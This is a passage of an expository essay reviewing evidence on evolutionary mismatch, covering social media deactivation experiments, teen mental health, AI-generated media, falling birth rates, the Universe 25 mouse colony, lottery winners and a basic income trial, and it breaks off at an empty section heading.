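Researchers can test whether a feed leaves people worse off by paying randomly chosen users to stop using it. Hunt Allcott and colleagues published an influential experiment of this kind in 2020, which Sunstein (2026) describes in *Social media, wasting time, and product traps*. They asked 2,743 Facebook users how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for a month, and the median answer was $100. The researchers then paid a random half of the 61 per cent who would accept less than $102 to deactivate. After four weeks, this group reported being happier, more satisfied with life,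 less anxious and less depressed than the other half, though they knew less about politics. Their overall well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile.

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment so far, run before the 2020 US election with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers paid 27 per cent to deactivate their accounts for six weeks and the rest to do so for only the first week, so the results measure the effect of five extra weeks. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. Either effect would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The Instagram result was no longer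 statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the many other outcomes they tested. For comparison, the average psychological intervention improves emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations.

App records help explain why the effects were so small. People who left Instagram moved all of their Instagram time to other apps, and people who left Facebook moved most of theirs. The experiment therefore mostly compared one app with another, so it can't show what a large cut in screen time would do.

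Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) tested a larger change in *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*. Evolutionary mismatch was one of their reasons for expecting constant access to do harm. They recruited 467 people who agreed to block all internet access on their phones for two weeks, while keeping calls, texts and the internet on their computers. Half began at once, and the other half waited two weeks and served as a comparison group. Phone use in the first group fell from 314 minutes a day to 161. Asked by text to rate how they felt from 1 to 10, the first group averaged 6.6 and the waiting group 6.0, a difference of 0.33 standard deviations. People also spent more time outdoors, exercising and seeing others in person while the block was on, and did better on a test of sustained attention.

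Castelo and colleagues also report that the block reduced symptoms of depression by more than antidepressants do, but this comparison is misleading. They measured the change from before the block to after it, whereas antidepressant trials subtract the improvement of patients who take a placebo. No placebo was possible here because people notice when their internet is blocked, and these volunteers probably expected to benefit. The main analysis also left out the third of participants who missed a survey, though including their available data gave similar results. The block probably helped, but it is uncertain how much.

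Only 119 of the 467 participants kept the block on for at least ten of the fourteen days, and some never installed it. A remedy that most volunteers can't follow for two weeks will do little for the general public, even if it works well for those who stick to it.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song measured this difficulty in 2020, with about 2,000 American adults. They paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of social media, browsers and YouTube over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. Six weeks after the payments stopped, it was still 12 minutes a day below the comparison group's, which suggests that the earlier use had been partly habit. Other participants got a tool that let them set their own daily limits, starting the next day. They had no financial reason to use it, but 89 per cent did, and their use fell by 22 minutes a day over twelve weeks,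 with no sign of the effect fading.

From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimated that people would use such apps 31 per cent less, or 48 fewer minutes a day on average, if they had no problems with self-control. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. The experiment predates the spread of short videos across most platforms, so the figures may now be too low.

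People can overuse a product and still benefit from it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that these self-control problems cost about $80 a year per American user, or $20 billion in total. Estimates of the value that people get from individual platforms range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year. But those estimates depend on what each user would demand to give up a platform while others keep using it, which is a poor guide to whether users are glad the platform exists.

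### Why people use what they wish did not exist

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked American college students how much money they would want for leaving TikTok or Instagram for a month, using real incentives to encourage truthful answers. According to *Social media is harming adolescents* (Haidt and Rausch, 2026), students wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram. When the offer depended on most other students at their college leaving too, the average price fell below zero, and many would have paid for everyone to leave.

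These answers are consistent if being the only one to leave is worse than staying. Suppose a student would be $5 a month better off if TikTok did not exist. But while her friends are on it, leaving would cost her $64 because she would miss their jokes and plans.

| The student's situation | Value to her per month |
|---|---|
| She and her friends all use TikTok | −$5 |
| Her friends use it and she does not | −$64 |
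| Nobody uses it | $0 |

She would pay up to $5 to be rid of TikTok, but she would demand $59 to leave it on her own. An economist who took the $59 as TikTok's value to her would wrongly conclude that it makes her much better off. She needs her friends to leave at the same time, as Yong and Kanazawa observed of people who quit a platform on their own. Her self-control is fine, and a tool for limiting screen time wouldn't help her.

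More than half of active Instagram users in the study preferred a world without Instagram, but only a third of active TikTok users preferred one without TikTok. In a separate survey of Americans aged 18 to 27 by Haidt and Rausch with the Harris Poll, 47 per cent wished TikTok had never been created, 34 per cent wished this of Instagram and 15 per cent of YouTube. YouTube also has a powerful recommender and takes up more of American teenagers' time than either of the others, so its low figure suggests that a well-tuned recommender isn't enough to make people regret a product. Fear of missing out, or comparison with people they know, may matter more.

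Sunstein found another sign of ambivalence in a 2018 pilot survey. Facebook users said they would want a median of $59 a month to give it up, but would pay only $1 to keep it, and 46 per cent would pay nothing. This gap is much larger than usual, since people typically ask about twice as much to give something up as they would pay to get it. Some users may consider Facebook a waste of time, but others were probably protesting at being charged for something that had always been free, so the $1 is no more reliable a measure of its value than the $59.

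### The dispute over teenagers

Adolescent mental health has worsened in the United States and many other Western countries since about 2012. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt blames much of this on smartphones and social media, an argument his book *The Anxious Generation* made famous. He and his collaborator Zach Rausch now divide the argument into two claims: that social media is unsafe for adolescents as they ordinarily use it, and that its spread contributed substantially to the decline. The second is harder to prove, and they acknowledge that experiments on today's users can't settle it.

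The evidence includes testimony from teenagers, parents and the companies' own staff. It also includes a study of 10,904 British 14-year-olds, in which girls who spent more than five hours a day on social media were 2.65 times as likely to be depressed as those who spent less than one. About a quarter of the girls were heavy users. If heavy use caused all of that difference and lighter use did no harm, heavy use would account for about 29 per cent of depression among the girls. If it caused half of the difference, the share would be about 15 per cent.

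Researchers disagree about whether social media use causes mental health problems or results from them. In *The great rewiring* (2024), a review of Haidt's book for *Nature*, the psychologist Candice Odgers wrote that science does not support the claim of an epidemic caused by technology. She argued that young people who already have mental health problems use social media more, or differently. Haidt and Rausch reply that the three studies she cited don't show that causation runs only from mental health problems to social media use. They cite research that followed thousands of American adolescents and found that heavier use predicted later symptoms, but they accept that some studies find effects in both directions.

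Critics also object that the effects are small. A 2022 review of 226 studies found a correlation of only 0.01 between social media use and general well-being. Haidt and Rausch point out that this general measure obscured correlations of 0.13 with depression and 0.18 with anxiety in the same review. They are right to separate the outcomes, but a correlation of 0.13 means that social media use is associated with less than 2 per cent of the variation in depression. A correlation this small can still reflect a serious risk for the heaviest users.

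In one analysis of 32 experiments with 5,544 participants, cutting social media use also reduced depression by 0.19 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.28. Those effects are several times larger than those in the Facebook and Instagram experiment, which had over six times as many participants. In many of the smaller trials, people cut their use of several platforms at once, which may explain some of the gap. But small studies are also more likely to be published if their results are striking.

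Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, argues that even a well-run trial of quitting doesn't test Haidt's theory, which concerns children who join social media and use it for years while nearly everyone around them does the same. When someone quits for three weeks, their friends are still looking at their phones and may be anxious, and the person who quit may miss the friends' plans. Such trials could therefore find small effects even if mass adoption has a large one. This is a good defence against the critics' argument, but it isn't evidence that the large effect exists, and Felton doesn't claim it is.

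Better evidence on mass adoption comes from technologies that reached some places before others. Studies in Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States found that mental health worsened where high-speed internet arrived, especially among young people and women. Broadband brings much besides social media, so Facebook's spread across American colleges in 2004 and 2005 provides more specific evidence. It also worsened students' mental health. Facebook had no news feed then, so an algorithm tuned for engagement can't have caused the harm, but easy comparison with hundreds of classmates might have.

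The psychologist Andrew Przybylski is more sceptical of the research as a whole. In *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026) note that most studies are correlational and that teenagers are poor judges of how long they spend online. They compared the sources behind reports by three American bodies and found that less than 1 per cent overlapped. The US Surgeon General's office wanted tighter limits on children's access, while the National Academies concluded that the research did not show social media causing changes in adolescent health across the population. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski share Felton's concern about trials in which people quit social media, but treat it as a reason to doubt that social media is harmful.

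International trends make a single explanation less likely. Haidt and Rausch report that life satisfaction among 15-year-olds fell in 40 of 47 countries and territories between 2015 and 2018. But according to the World Happiness Report (2026), people under 25 are happier than they were twenty years ago in 85 of 136 countries. Most of these countries adopted social media over the same period, so it either affects young people differently from place to place or is weaker than other influences on their happiness. *Testing the causal impact of social media reduction around the globe* describes a trial planned for 23 countries, which should help because it will take into account differences in income, inequality and democracy.

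On present evidence, heavy social media use probably makes some adolescents, particularly girls, more anxious or depressed. It is still unclear whether it caused most of the decline in adolescent mental health since 2012.

### Courts and age limits

Courts have had to decide whether companies made their products addictive on purpose. Haidt and Rausch quote an internal Meta email that names "total teen time spent" as the company's overall goal. A senior data scientist there warned that pursuing more frequent visits could make the product more addictive, and compared its intermittent rewards to a slot machine's. In March 2026, in *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a jury found Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms. Thousands of other lawsuits make similar allegations. The verdict supports the view that the companies acted knowingly, but one person's case doesn't show how many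 other users were harmed.

In December 2025 Australia began requiring many platforms to keep out all children under 16. By mid-January the government reported that companies had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. The companies responded to the law, but the figure doesn't measure how many children stopped using the platforms, because one child can hold several accounts and open new ones with a false age. It also doesn't measure whether children slept better or felt less anxious. Deseret News (2026) reports that Denmark, France and Spain are planning similar rules.

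If social media is a collective trap, a ban for under-16s could help where individual advice fails, because children would not have to leave alone. In a 2025 British survey, 55 per cent of those aged 16 to 24 said life would be better if the country introduced such a ban, and 22 per cent said it would be worse. Odgers opposes these bans, according to Platformer's *Why social media bans are gaining steam*, and has warned that blaming social media could distract from the real causes of the youth mental health crisis. Teenagers would also lose something they value, since 74 per cent of American teenagers say social media makes them feel more connected to their friends' lives.

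### AI-made songs and videos

Until recently a recommender could choose only among things that people had made. Generative AI removes that limit too, which raises the fear that an endless supply of synthetic songs and videos will take over people's attention. In September 2025 Meta launched Vibes and OpenAI launched Sora, both feeds of short AI-made videos. Sora reached a million downloads in less than five days, but OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close the app. Early curiosity was not enough to sustain the product, but the closure doesn't prove that people had lost interest, because video is expensive to generate.

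The figures for music are better. The streaming service Deezer reports in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks account for only 1 to 3 per cent of streams. Even that share overstates demand, because up to 85 per cent of streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, typically bots playing songs to collect royalties. If the fraudulent share is still 85 per cent, real people's streams of AI tracks make up 0.15 to 0.45 per cent of all streams.

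Plentiful supply doesn't win attention by itself. Listeners have only so many hours, and releasing 90,000 new songs in a day doesn't give them more. Popularity also tends to increase further popularity. In the MusicLab experiment, which Lerman describes, people chose among songs by unknown artists, ranked by earlier downloads. Songs that got an early lead attracted more listeners because they were easier to see, and a song's quality was a weak predictor of its success. Almost any new track therefore starts at a disadvantage to famous ones, whether a person or an AI made it. A fair comparison would be between AI tracks and human tracks released on the same day, most of which probably find few listeners too.

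Deezer also labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, so its figures reflect how they do without being recommended. A service with different incentives might recommend them heavily, especially if it owned the tracks and paid no royalties on them. It could also generate new versions of whatever each listener skipped least. The low share of streams that AI tracks get on Deezer is no evidence of how people would respond to an unlimited supply of music tuned to them individually.

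## Contraception, pornography and falling birth rates

Animals usually have more young when food is plentiful, but people in rich countries have far fewer children than their poorer ancestors did. This may be the largest human mismatch if judged by biological fitness alone, but it may hardly be a mismatch if judged by well-being.

### Desires that once produced children

The usual evolutionary explanation for falling birth rates is that selection never gave people a strong desire for many descendants. Such a desire was unnecessary because ancestors who wanted sex, sought status and grew attached to their babies left descendants anyway. With reliable contraception, people can now satisfy all three of those desires and have only one child.

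Some everyday behaviour fits this account. If men wanted descendants as much as they want sex, they would pay to donate to sperm banks, but the banks have to pay them. Many couples who could afford more children stop at two, which suggests that the desire to care for children is satisfied fairly early. American parents whose first two children are the same sex are about six percentage points more likely to have a third than parents of a boy and a girl, so for some of them, having both a boy and a girl matters more than the number of children. People do also want descendants. Many societies prize large families, and some people endure years of fertility treatment. But this desire seems to be weaker than the desire for sex and to vary more with circumstances.

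The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan put more weight on status. He argued that people evolved to pursue wealth and standing, and to balance births against them, because until recently both led to surviving descendants. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran, 2016) compares his explanation, which attributes the decline to a labour market that rewards skill and where parents can spend almost without limit on preparing each child, with the one that attributes it to modern contraception.

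The timing of the fall in births favours Kaplan's account. According to *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions*, a study of Finland, births began falling in most European countries in the second half of the nineteenth century, long before the pill. Couples then relied largely on withdrawal and abstinence, which take effort, so they must already have wanted smaller families. Modern contraception made smaller families much easier to achieve.

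### How far births have fallen

The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have if each age group's current birth rate lasted throughout her life. The replacement rate, which keeps a population stable, is about 2.1 where few children die. Economics Observatory's *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy?* puts the world's fertility rate at over five in the 1960s and about 2.25 in 2023. In *Terra Incognita*, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) put the replacement rate for the whole world at about 2.2, because child mortality is higher in poor countries, and think humanity is probably now below it.

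The European Union's fertility rate was 1.34 in 2024, the lowest since the series began in 2001 (The Brussels Times, *EU fertility falls to historic low, exposing decades-long population challenge*, 2026). *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) reports rates of 0.87 for Singapore in 2025 and about 0.8 for South Korea, even after two years of increases.

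Many middle-income countries now have similar fertility rates. In *The global fertility crisis is worse than you think*, Pielke (2025) gives rates of 1.06 for Colombia, 1.44 for Iran and 1.48 for Turkey, all below the United States. Mexico's rate fell from about seven in 1970 to 1.6 in 2023, according to Scientific American's *What Falling Global Birth Rates Really Mean for the Future*. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that the recent decline is concentrated in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer, less educated women, which is hard to explain if wealth itself reduces births.

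Annual rates exaggerate the decline while women are postponing births. As a rule of thumb, if the average age at childbirth rises by 0.1 years every year, the total fertility rate will be about 10 per cent below the number of children women eventually have. If women will eventually average 1.8 children, the rate would be about 1.62. Postponement clearly explains part of the American decline. Mann (2026), in *U.S. birth rate drops to record low*, reports that women over 30 are having more children while the overall rate falls. But Kearney and Levine (2025), in *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?*, show that women are also having fewer children over their lifetimes, and that more women in each generation have none.

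### Four generations of Swedish families

Having a small family could still increase a person's long-term fitness if better-educated and richer children had more children themselves. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, tested this on 13,672 people born in an Uppsala hospital between 1915 and 1929, using Swedish registers to trace their descendants up to 2009.

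People from families with one or two children had school marks 0.33 standard deviations higher than people from families with seven or more, and family incomes 0.21 standard deviations higher. They were also more likely to go to university. These advantages were greatest where the parents were already well off. They weakened over time but were still detectable among the parents' great-grandchildren.

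These advantages did not produce more descendants. To measure long-term fitness, Goodman and colleagues estimated how many more children each living descendant would have and weighted the figure by relatedness. A grandchild who could expect two more children, for example, counted as 0.5. Fitness rose in almost a straight line with the number of children a person had, and large families were at no disadvantage in later generations. Parents who limited their families had descendants who were more successful but fewer in number.

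The result for wealth is less clear. People born to professional and managerial families had slightly higher fitness than the children of unskilled workers, by 0.10 standard deviations, largely because men from poor families more often stayed childless. But the parents' social position had no effect on how many children their grandchildren had.

*Cognitive ability and fertility amongst Swedish men* found a similar pattern when it compared brothers. Men in the lowest category of test scores had 0.58 fewer children than men with an IQ of 100, and men in the highest had 0.14 more. But in Chile, *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position* found that women of higher social position had fewer children. Wealth can therefore raise or lower fertility. Even when fertility rises, the increase is tiny compared with the number of children a rich family could feed.

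### Why people have fewer children

Yong, Lim and colleagues (2026) develop the status explanation in *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition*. They argue that cities and media surround people with rivals and exaggerated signs of success, so people underestimate their own standing and put off having children while they try to catch up. In East Asia, an "education fever" adds to the pressure. The Swedish results support part of this, since small families did give children an advantage. PsyPost's *Desire for social status may lead individuals to marry later* (2023) describes a study linking the desire for status to marrying later and wanting fewer children, though the study had not separated status competition from related influences.

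The theory fits Singapore and South Korea well. But Yong and colleagues say that fertility is lowest in industrialised societies that prize achievement, which doesn't explain why Colombia's rate is below the EU average. They could reply that phones now show Colombians the same displays of wealth. To test that, researchers would need to check whether anxiety about status rose before births fell.

The economist Claudia Goldin emphasises women's opportunities. In her account of the United States, *Downside of Fertility*, women gained more control over their lives, stayed in education longer, married later and wanted careers. Many of the best-paid jobs are "greedy": they pay disproportionately well for evenings and weekends, so a couple who share childcare equally give up a lot of income. This explanation doesn't require a mismatch, since women who can support themselves may refuse arrangements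 that their grandmothers had to accept. It also fits South Korea, where women's careers have changed faster than men's share of housework, but it doesn't explain why Finland, a fairly egalitarian country, has a fertility rate of only about 1.3.

Lisa Dettling and Melissa Kearney estimated in 2014 that a $10,000 rise in American house prices increased births by about 5 per cent among owners and reduced them by about 2.4 per cent among non-owners. The overall effect on births therefore depends on how many young adults own their homes.

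People are also forming couples later, or not at all. Do the Math's *The Smartphone Hypothesis* (2026) argues that phones are to blame because they take time from meeting in person and make real people seem dull compared with their online profiles. The evidence is a correlation, and much else changed as smartphones spread. Mexico's fertility rate had already fallen from seven births per woman to about two by 2014. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick conclude that smartphones have sped up the decline more than they have caused it.

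Kearney and Levine think parenthood has become less central to adult life as norms have changed and people have found more alternatives to it. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick also favour changed norms as the explanation, though "more by elimination than by conviction". They conjecture that modernity itself is responsible, because a society of large organisations and formal credentials makes a third child expensive and childlessness cheap. Since children come in whole numbers, they argue, it takes very little to move a generation from 1.8 children per woman to 1.3. But that drop means 50 fewer births per hundred women. Half the women would have to stop one child sooner, or a quarter would have to have none instead of two. A small change in costs could do this only if many couples were already nearly undecided.

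Norms probably matter a good deal, but "modernity" is too broad an explanation to test easily. Money has had little visible effect on the birth rate in Singapore, which committed almost S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives for 2026 after years of such support. The rate might have been even lower without the earlier payments.

### Pornography and partnered sex

Pornography is probably a tuned stimulus, because websites can record which images hold viewers' attention longest and show them more of the same. Yong and colleagues argue that sexualised media feeds men's interest in casual sex with a variety of partners and weakens their motivation for long-term courtship. They don't measure any effect on births.

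Young people are having less sex. Peter Ueda and colleagues found that the share of American men aged 18 to 24 who had had no sex in the past year rose from 19 per cent in 2000–2002 to 31 per cent in 2016–2018. Free online pornography spread over the same period. Debby Herbenick and colleagues compared American surveys from 2009 and 2018 and found that partnered sex and masturbation had both become less common among adolescents. If pornography were replacing partners, masturbation should have become more common.

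Research on couples is no more conclusive. Samuel Perry and Cyrus Schleifer found that married Americans who began using pornography between two surveys had an 11 per cent chance of divorcing by the next survey, compared with 6 per cent for others. Some may have turned to pornography because the marriage was already failing. In a 1989 experiment, men who had looked at magazine nudes reported loving their partners less. Rhonda Balzarini and colleagues repeated it three times with larger samples and found no effect, although one viewing can't show what years of use would do.

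The decline in partnered sex among the young is well established, but pornography's role in it is uncertain, and there is almost no direct evidence that pornography has reduced births. Sex and births are only loosely connected where couples use contraception until they want a child, so less sex mostly means fewer unplanned pregnancies. Artificial partners could be a stronger substitute than pornography because they also offer company.

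### Miller's explanation of the Fermi paradox

The physicist Enrico Fermi asked why humans had seen no sign of aliens, if an expanding species could colonise the galaxy within a few million years. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller proposed that aliens lose interest in colonising it. He argues in *Runaway consumerism explains the Fermi Paradox* (2006):

1. Evolved minds can't track biological fitness itself, so they pursue cues of it, such as tasty food and attractive mates.
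2. Technology can provide real benefits, but it can provide the cues alone more cheaply. Watching *Friends* takes less effort than having friends.
3. These substitutes improve faster than psychological resistance to them evolves.
4. A technological species therefore spends more on its pleasures and less on its children and on hard projects such as space travel. Most such species gradually die out.
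5. Some lineages may resist, because personality is partly heritable. Their descendants would value self-control and child-rearing, would abhor virtual entertainment and contraception, and would inherit the planet.

Miller thought the last step had already begun among Christian and Muslim fundamentalists and anti-consumerism activists.

The first two steps are sound, at least for many goods, but the fourth is much weaker. Miller linked the printing press to smaller families, but in most of Europe births began to fall about four centuries after Gutenberg. The better-supported explanations for the decline involve schooling, work and marriage, with entertainment playing at most a minor role. Miller also complained that talented graduates were designing games instead of rockets, yet the world now launches at least four times as many rockets into orbit each year as it did in 2006. Iran's fertility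 rate of 1.44 suggests that religious government does little to prevent small families.

### How quickly selection could act

Miller's exception depends on how strongly children inherit their parents' fertility. In the simplest model, the average number of children rises in each generation by

h² × V / m

where h² is heritability (the share of variation in family size that comes from genes), V is the variance in the number of children people have, and m is the average number. The table assumes that V and m both start at 1.5, that the yearly pace stays constant, and that a generation lasts 30 years.

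| Heritability | Rise per generation | Years to get from 1.5 to 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 90 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 180 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 900 |

Twin studies often estimate the heritability of fertility at 0.2 or more, which would lead birth rates to recover within a century. But genes that led to large families in one generation may have little effect in the next, when conditions have changed. In Uppsala, people from families of seven or more had only 0.05 standard deviations more children than people from families of one or two, a difference that could be due to chance. This weak relationship is closer to the table's last row than to its first. Changes in the environment can also overwhelm selection, as they did in Mexico, where the fertility rate fell by more than five children per woman in about two generations.

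Demographers have expected a rebound for other reasons. *Bayesian Population Projections for the United Nations* (2014) models fertility as drifting back towards 2.1 children per woman after the long decline ends, an assumption based on rises in some countries that had reached that stage. Since then, according to *Demographic Transitions Past and Present* (2026), fertility has fallen further in many countries that were already below replacement, and the UN has made sizable downward revisions to its projections. In 2019 the economists Jason Collins and Lionel Page replaced the model's drift with heritable fertility and projected a larger future population than the UN did. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect only a small rebound as women stop postponing births, although they say AI or a change in the make-up of the population could alter this.

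A single expanding group could change the trend without any genetic change if it passed on its customs. The group grows as long as its average number of children, multiplied by the share who stay, exceeds about 2.1. Suppose 1 per cent of people belong to a group that averages six children and keeps two-thirds of them, while everyone else, including those who leave, averages 1.5. The group makes up 14 per cent of the population after three generations and about 40 per cent after five. Generations shrink until the third, which is about half the size of the original, and then start to grow again.

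Some groups still have large families. The Amish of North America, for example, have doubled in number roughly every twenty years. They might have fewer children if they became richer or ran short of farmland, and a group that relies on its neighbours' hospitals and markets can't replace those neighbours without changing. But low fertility would end in extinction only if every such group gave up its large families or lost most of its children to the outside world.

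Miller's exception for resistant lineages undermines his solution to the Fermi paradox. Even if those lineages took ten thousand years to recover, that would be less than 1 per cent of the time needed to colonise the galaxy. His solution therefore explains a short delay rather than permanent silence, unless the survivors also prefer to stay at home. A dwindling species could also send machines. Miller's alternative explanation, that intelligent life is rarer than people assume, does not depend on assumptions about how every alien species behaves.

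Selection is also far too slow to adapt people to AI. Even the fastest recovery in the table takes 90 years, while the abilities of AI agents have changed greatly in just over a year.

### Whether low fertility harms the people who choose it

If natural selection raised birth rates again, people would not necessarily be better off. Someone who wants one child, has one and enjoys the free time has low reproductive fitness but no obvious problem. Contraception has also spared many women dangerous pregnancies and let them finish their education.

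In a 2025 survey of 14 countries for the United Nations Population Fund, 39 per cent of respondents said that financial limitations had led or would lead them to have fewer children than they wanted. About a third of adults said that they or their partner had had an unintended pregnancy. Both outcomes go against people's own wishes, and a birth rate could rise either because fewer people have to settle for a smaller family than they want or because more have unintended pregnancies.

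Private choices can also burden others. *Human population dynamics as a Bayesian inverse transport problem* (2026) models a population whose couples suddenly start having one child each. The number of workers per retired person holds steady for 15 years and reaches its lowest point about 65 years after births fall, when the first small generation begins to retire. If AI and robots did most of the work by then, a shortage of workers would matter much less. But people would still have fewer siblings, cousins and grandchildren.

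## People who no longer need to work

If machines did most of the work, people would lose the routine, companionship and status that jobs now provide. Writers who expect this to go badly often cite Universe 25, a colony of mice that had unlimited food and died out.

### Universe 25

John Calhoun, who studied animal behaviour at the US National Institute of Mental Health, started the colony in July 1968. *Death Squared* (1973) describes a pen 2.57 metres square, with walls too high for the mice to escape. Wire tunnels led up the walls to 256 nest boxes, each big enough for 15 mice. Calhoun calculated that the pen could supply enough food for 9,500 mice, water for 6,144 and shelter for 3,840. It had no predators, and the four founding pairs came from a breeding colony with strict precautions against disease.

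| Day | What happened | Mice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Calhoun put in the founders | 8 |
| 104 | The first litters were born | – |
| 315 | Growth slowed sharply | 620 |
| 560 | The population peaked | 2,200 |
| 600 | The last pup to survive weaning was born | – |
| 1,444 | Calhoun's last count in the paper | 122 |

Calhoun blamed a shortage of social places. In the wild, young mice that find no place in a group move away. In the pen, 14 groups with 150 adults had taken all the best space by the time growth slowed, and 470 young were growing up with nowhere to go. Males that lost the contest for a place gathered in the middle of the floor, where they attacked one another. The dominant males could not keep driving off so many challengers. Nursing females took over the fighting and began to attack their own pups.

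Pups that left the nest too early never learned to court or raise young. Many of the males born later only ate, drank, slept and groomed, and Calhoun called them the "beautiful ones". In a smaller pen he ran at the same time, only 18 per cent of 148 late-born females had ever conceived. A colleague moved some mice from crowded pens to roomy ones, where they still hardly bred. The last mouse in Universe 25 had died by spring 1973, according to the magazine Distillations.

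### What the mice lacked

The experiment now appears in writing about AI. *We Are as Gods*, a 2026 book by the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis and the journalist Steven Kotler, warns of a mismatch between ancient brains and modern technology, according to Kirkus Reviews. An article based on the book, Huxiu's *富足AI时代，人类如何保持战斗力* (2026), retells Universe 25 and concludes that the mice died because nothing challenged them. It recommends spending 15 minutes a day on creative work that an AI could have done.

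This is nearly the reverse of what Calhoun described. His mice competed so severely for social positions that, in his view, it destroyed their normal behaviour. They had plenty of food but little space and no exit, and the food mattered mainly because it let the pen fill up. Melchor reports in *Universe 25 Experiment* (2022) that in some of Calhoun's other experiments, extra rooms let the animals avoid unwanted contact, which prevented most of the social damage. Calhoun also had no comparison colony with the same number of mice and less food, so he could not have shown that abundant food caused the harm.

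It is also unclear how often the result would recur. According to Melchor, Universe 25 was the first crowding experiment Calhoun ran to completion, and nobody has repeated it exactly. In *The Calhoun Experiment Study by Means of Agent-Based Modeling*, Gwizdałła and Duś (2026) simulated the growth phase 100 times with identical settings, and population size varied by several tens of per cent. They could reproduce the later collapse only by assuming that crowding does lasting damage to each mouse's breeding, which a test of Calhoun's theory would need to show. Their work also reveals an inconsistency in Calhoun's figures. He reported that the colony doubled about every 55 days at first, but with no litters before day 104, eight mice would have had to double about every 34 days to reach 620 by day 315.

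*Does Mouse Utopia Exist?*, a critical review on gwern.net, found only two similar experiments by other researchers. In a 1966 thesis, Kessler mixed four strains of mice and reached a higher density than Calhoun, with less than 20 square centimetres of space per mouse compared with about 30 square centimetres of floor in Universe 25. Pregnancies became rarer and many pups died, but the populations stayed stable, and mice that moved to roomier pens bred again. In 1971, Hammock found that population growth in another strain stopped at a low density and that numbers recovered after culls.

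The review suggests that disease or harmful mutations might explain the collapse instead. Disease is possible, because Calhoun found nothing important when he tested for bacteria at peak density, but his tests would have missed a virus. Mutations are less likely, because the colony bred for less than two years, only a handful of generations. Universe 25 is therefore weak evidence about crowded mice, and even weaker evidence about people who have money, space and the freedom to leave.

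### Lottery winners

*The Psychology of an AI Utopia* (Human Progress, 2026) suggests that people evolved under scarcity and may become fragile or lose their sense of purpose when life gets too easy. The essay illustrates this with the film *Wall-E* and the novel *Brave New World*. Lotteries provide better evidence than fiction, because chance decides which of two players with the same number of tickets gets the money.

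In a 2017 study using Swedish registers, David Cesarini, Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and colleagues found that lottery winners' annual earnings fell by about 1.1 per cent of the prize, so someone who won $100,000 earned roughly $1,100 a year less. The fall began at once, lasted at least ten years, and was similar across ages and sexes. American winners seem to cut back about twice as much, earning around $2,300 a year less for each $100,000 won, according to estimates by Mikhail Golosov and colleagues.

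The Swedish team found no sign that winning improved or damaged adults' physical health. Their 2016 study ruled out even a modest effect on deaths over the following ten years. In a later survey of more than 3,000 players, large prizes made people more satisfied with their lives, and the effect had not faded 5 to 22 years after the draw. The effect was small, at about 0.04 standard deviations per $100,000, which would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to between the 51st and 52nd. The effects on happiness and mental health were even smaller.

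This contradicts the popular belief that winners soon return to their old level of satisfaction. That belief comes in large part from a 1978 study by Philip Brickman and colleagues, who compared 22 Illinois winners with 22 other people. The winners rated themselves slightly happier, but the study was too small to detect an effect the size of the one the Swedish team found.

Averages could still hide a few ruined winners. An American financial education charity has disowned the widely quoted claim, usually credited to it, that 70 per cent of winners go broke. Scott Hankins and colleagues compared Florida lottery winners who received $50,000 to $150,000 with those who received less than $10,000. Those with the bigger prizes were less likely to go bankrupt in the first two years and more likely to in the next three. The money postponed bankruptcy for some people without preventing it, which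 is disappointing but very different from mass ruin.

Few of these prizes were large enough to live on for life. The studies therefore show what people do when they need to work somewhat less, and most winners keep working.

### A thousand dollars a month

OpenResearch, a non-profit that Sam Altman of OpenAI helped to fund, tested a regular income instead of a single prize. From late 2020 it paid 1,000 low-income adults in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, and paid 2,000 similar people $50 a month for comparison. Participants were 21 to 40 years old, and their average household income before the trial was about $30,000 a year.

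In results first published in 2024, Eva Vivalt and colleagues found that people who got the larger payment worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group. Their annual income, excluding the payments, was about $1,500 lower. Since they received $11,400 a year more than the comparison group, their other income was about 13 cents lower for each extra dollar. They spent more of the freed time on leisure than on any other activity. The team found little evidence that people used the money to move into better jobs.

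Stress and mental distress fell in the first year, but by the second year the two groups had similar levels of both. Physical health did not measurably change. The results do not support the idea that unearned income makes people's lives much worse, or that it makes them much better. Participants knew the payments would stop after three years, which gave them a strong reason to stay employed, so a permanent income might reduce work by more.

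### Losing a job and leaving one

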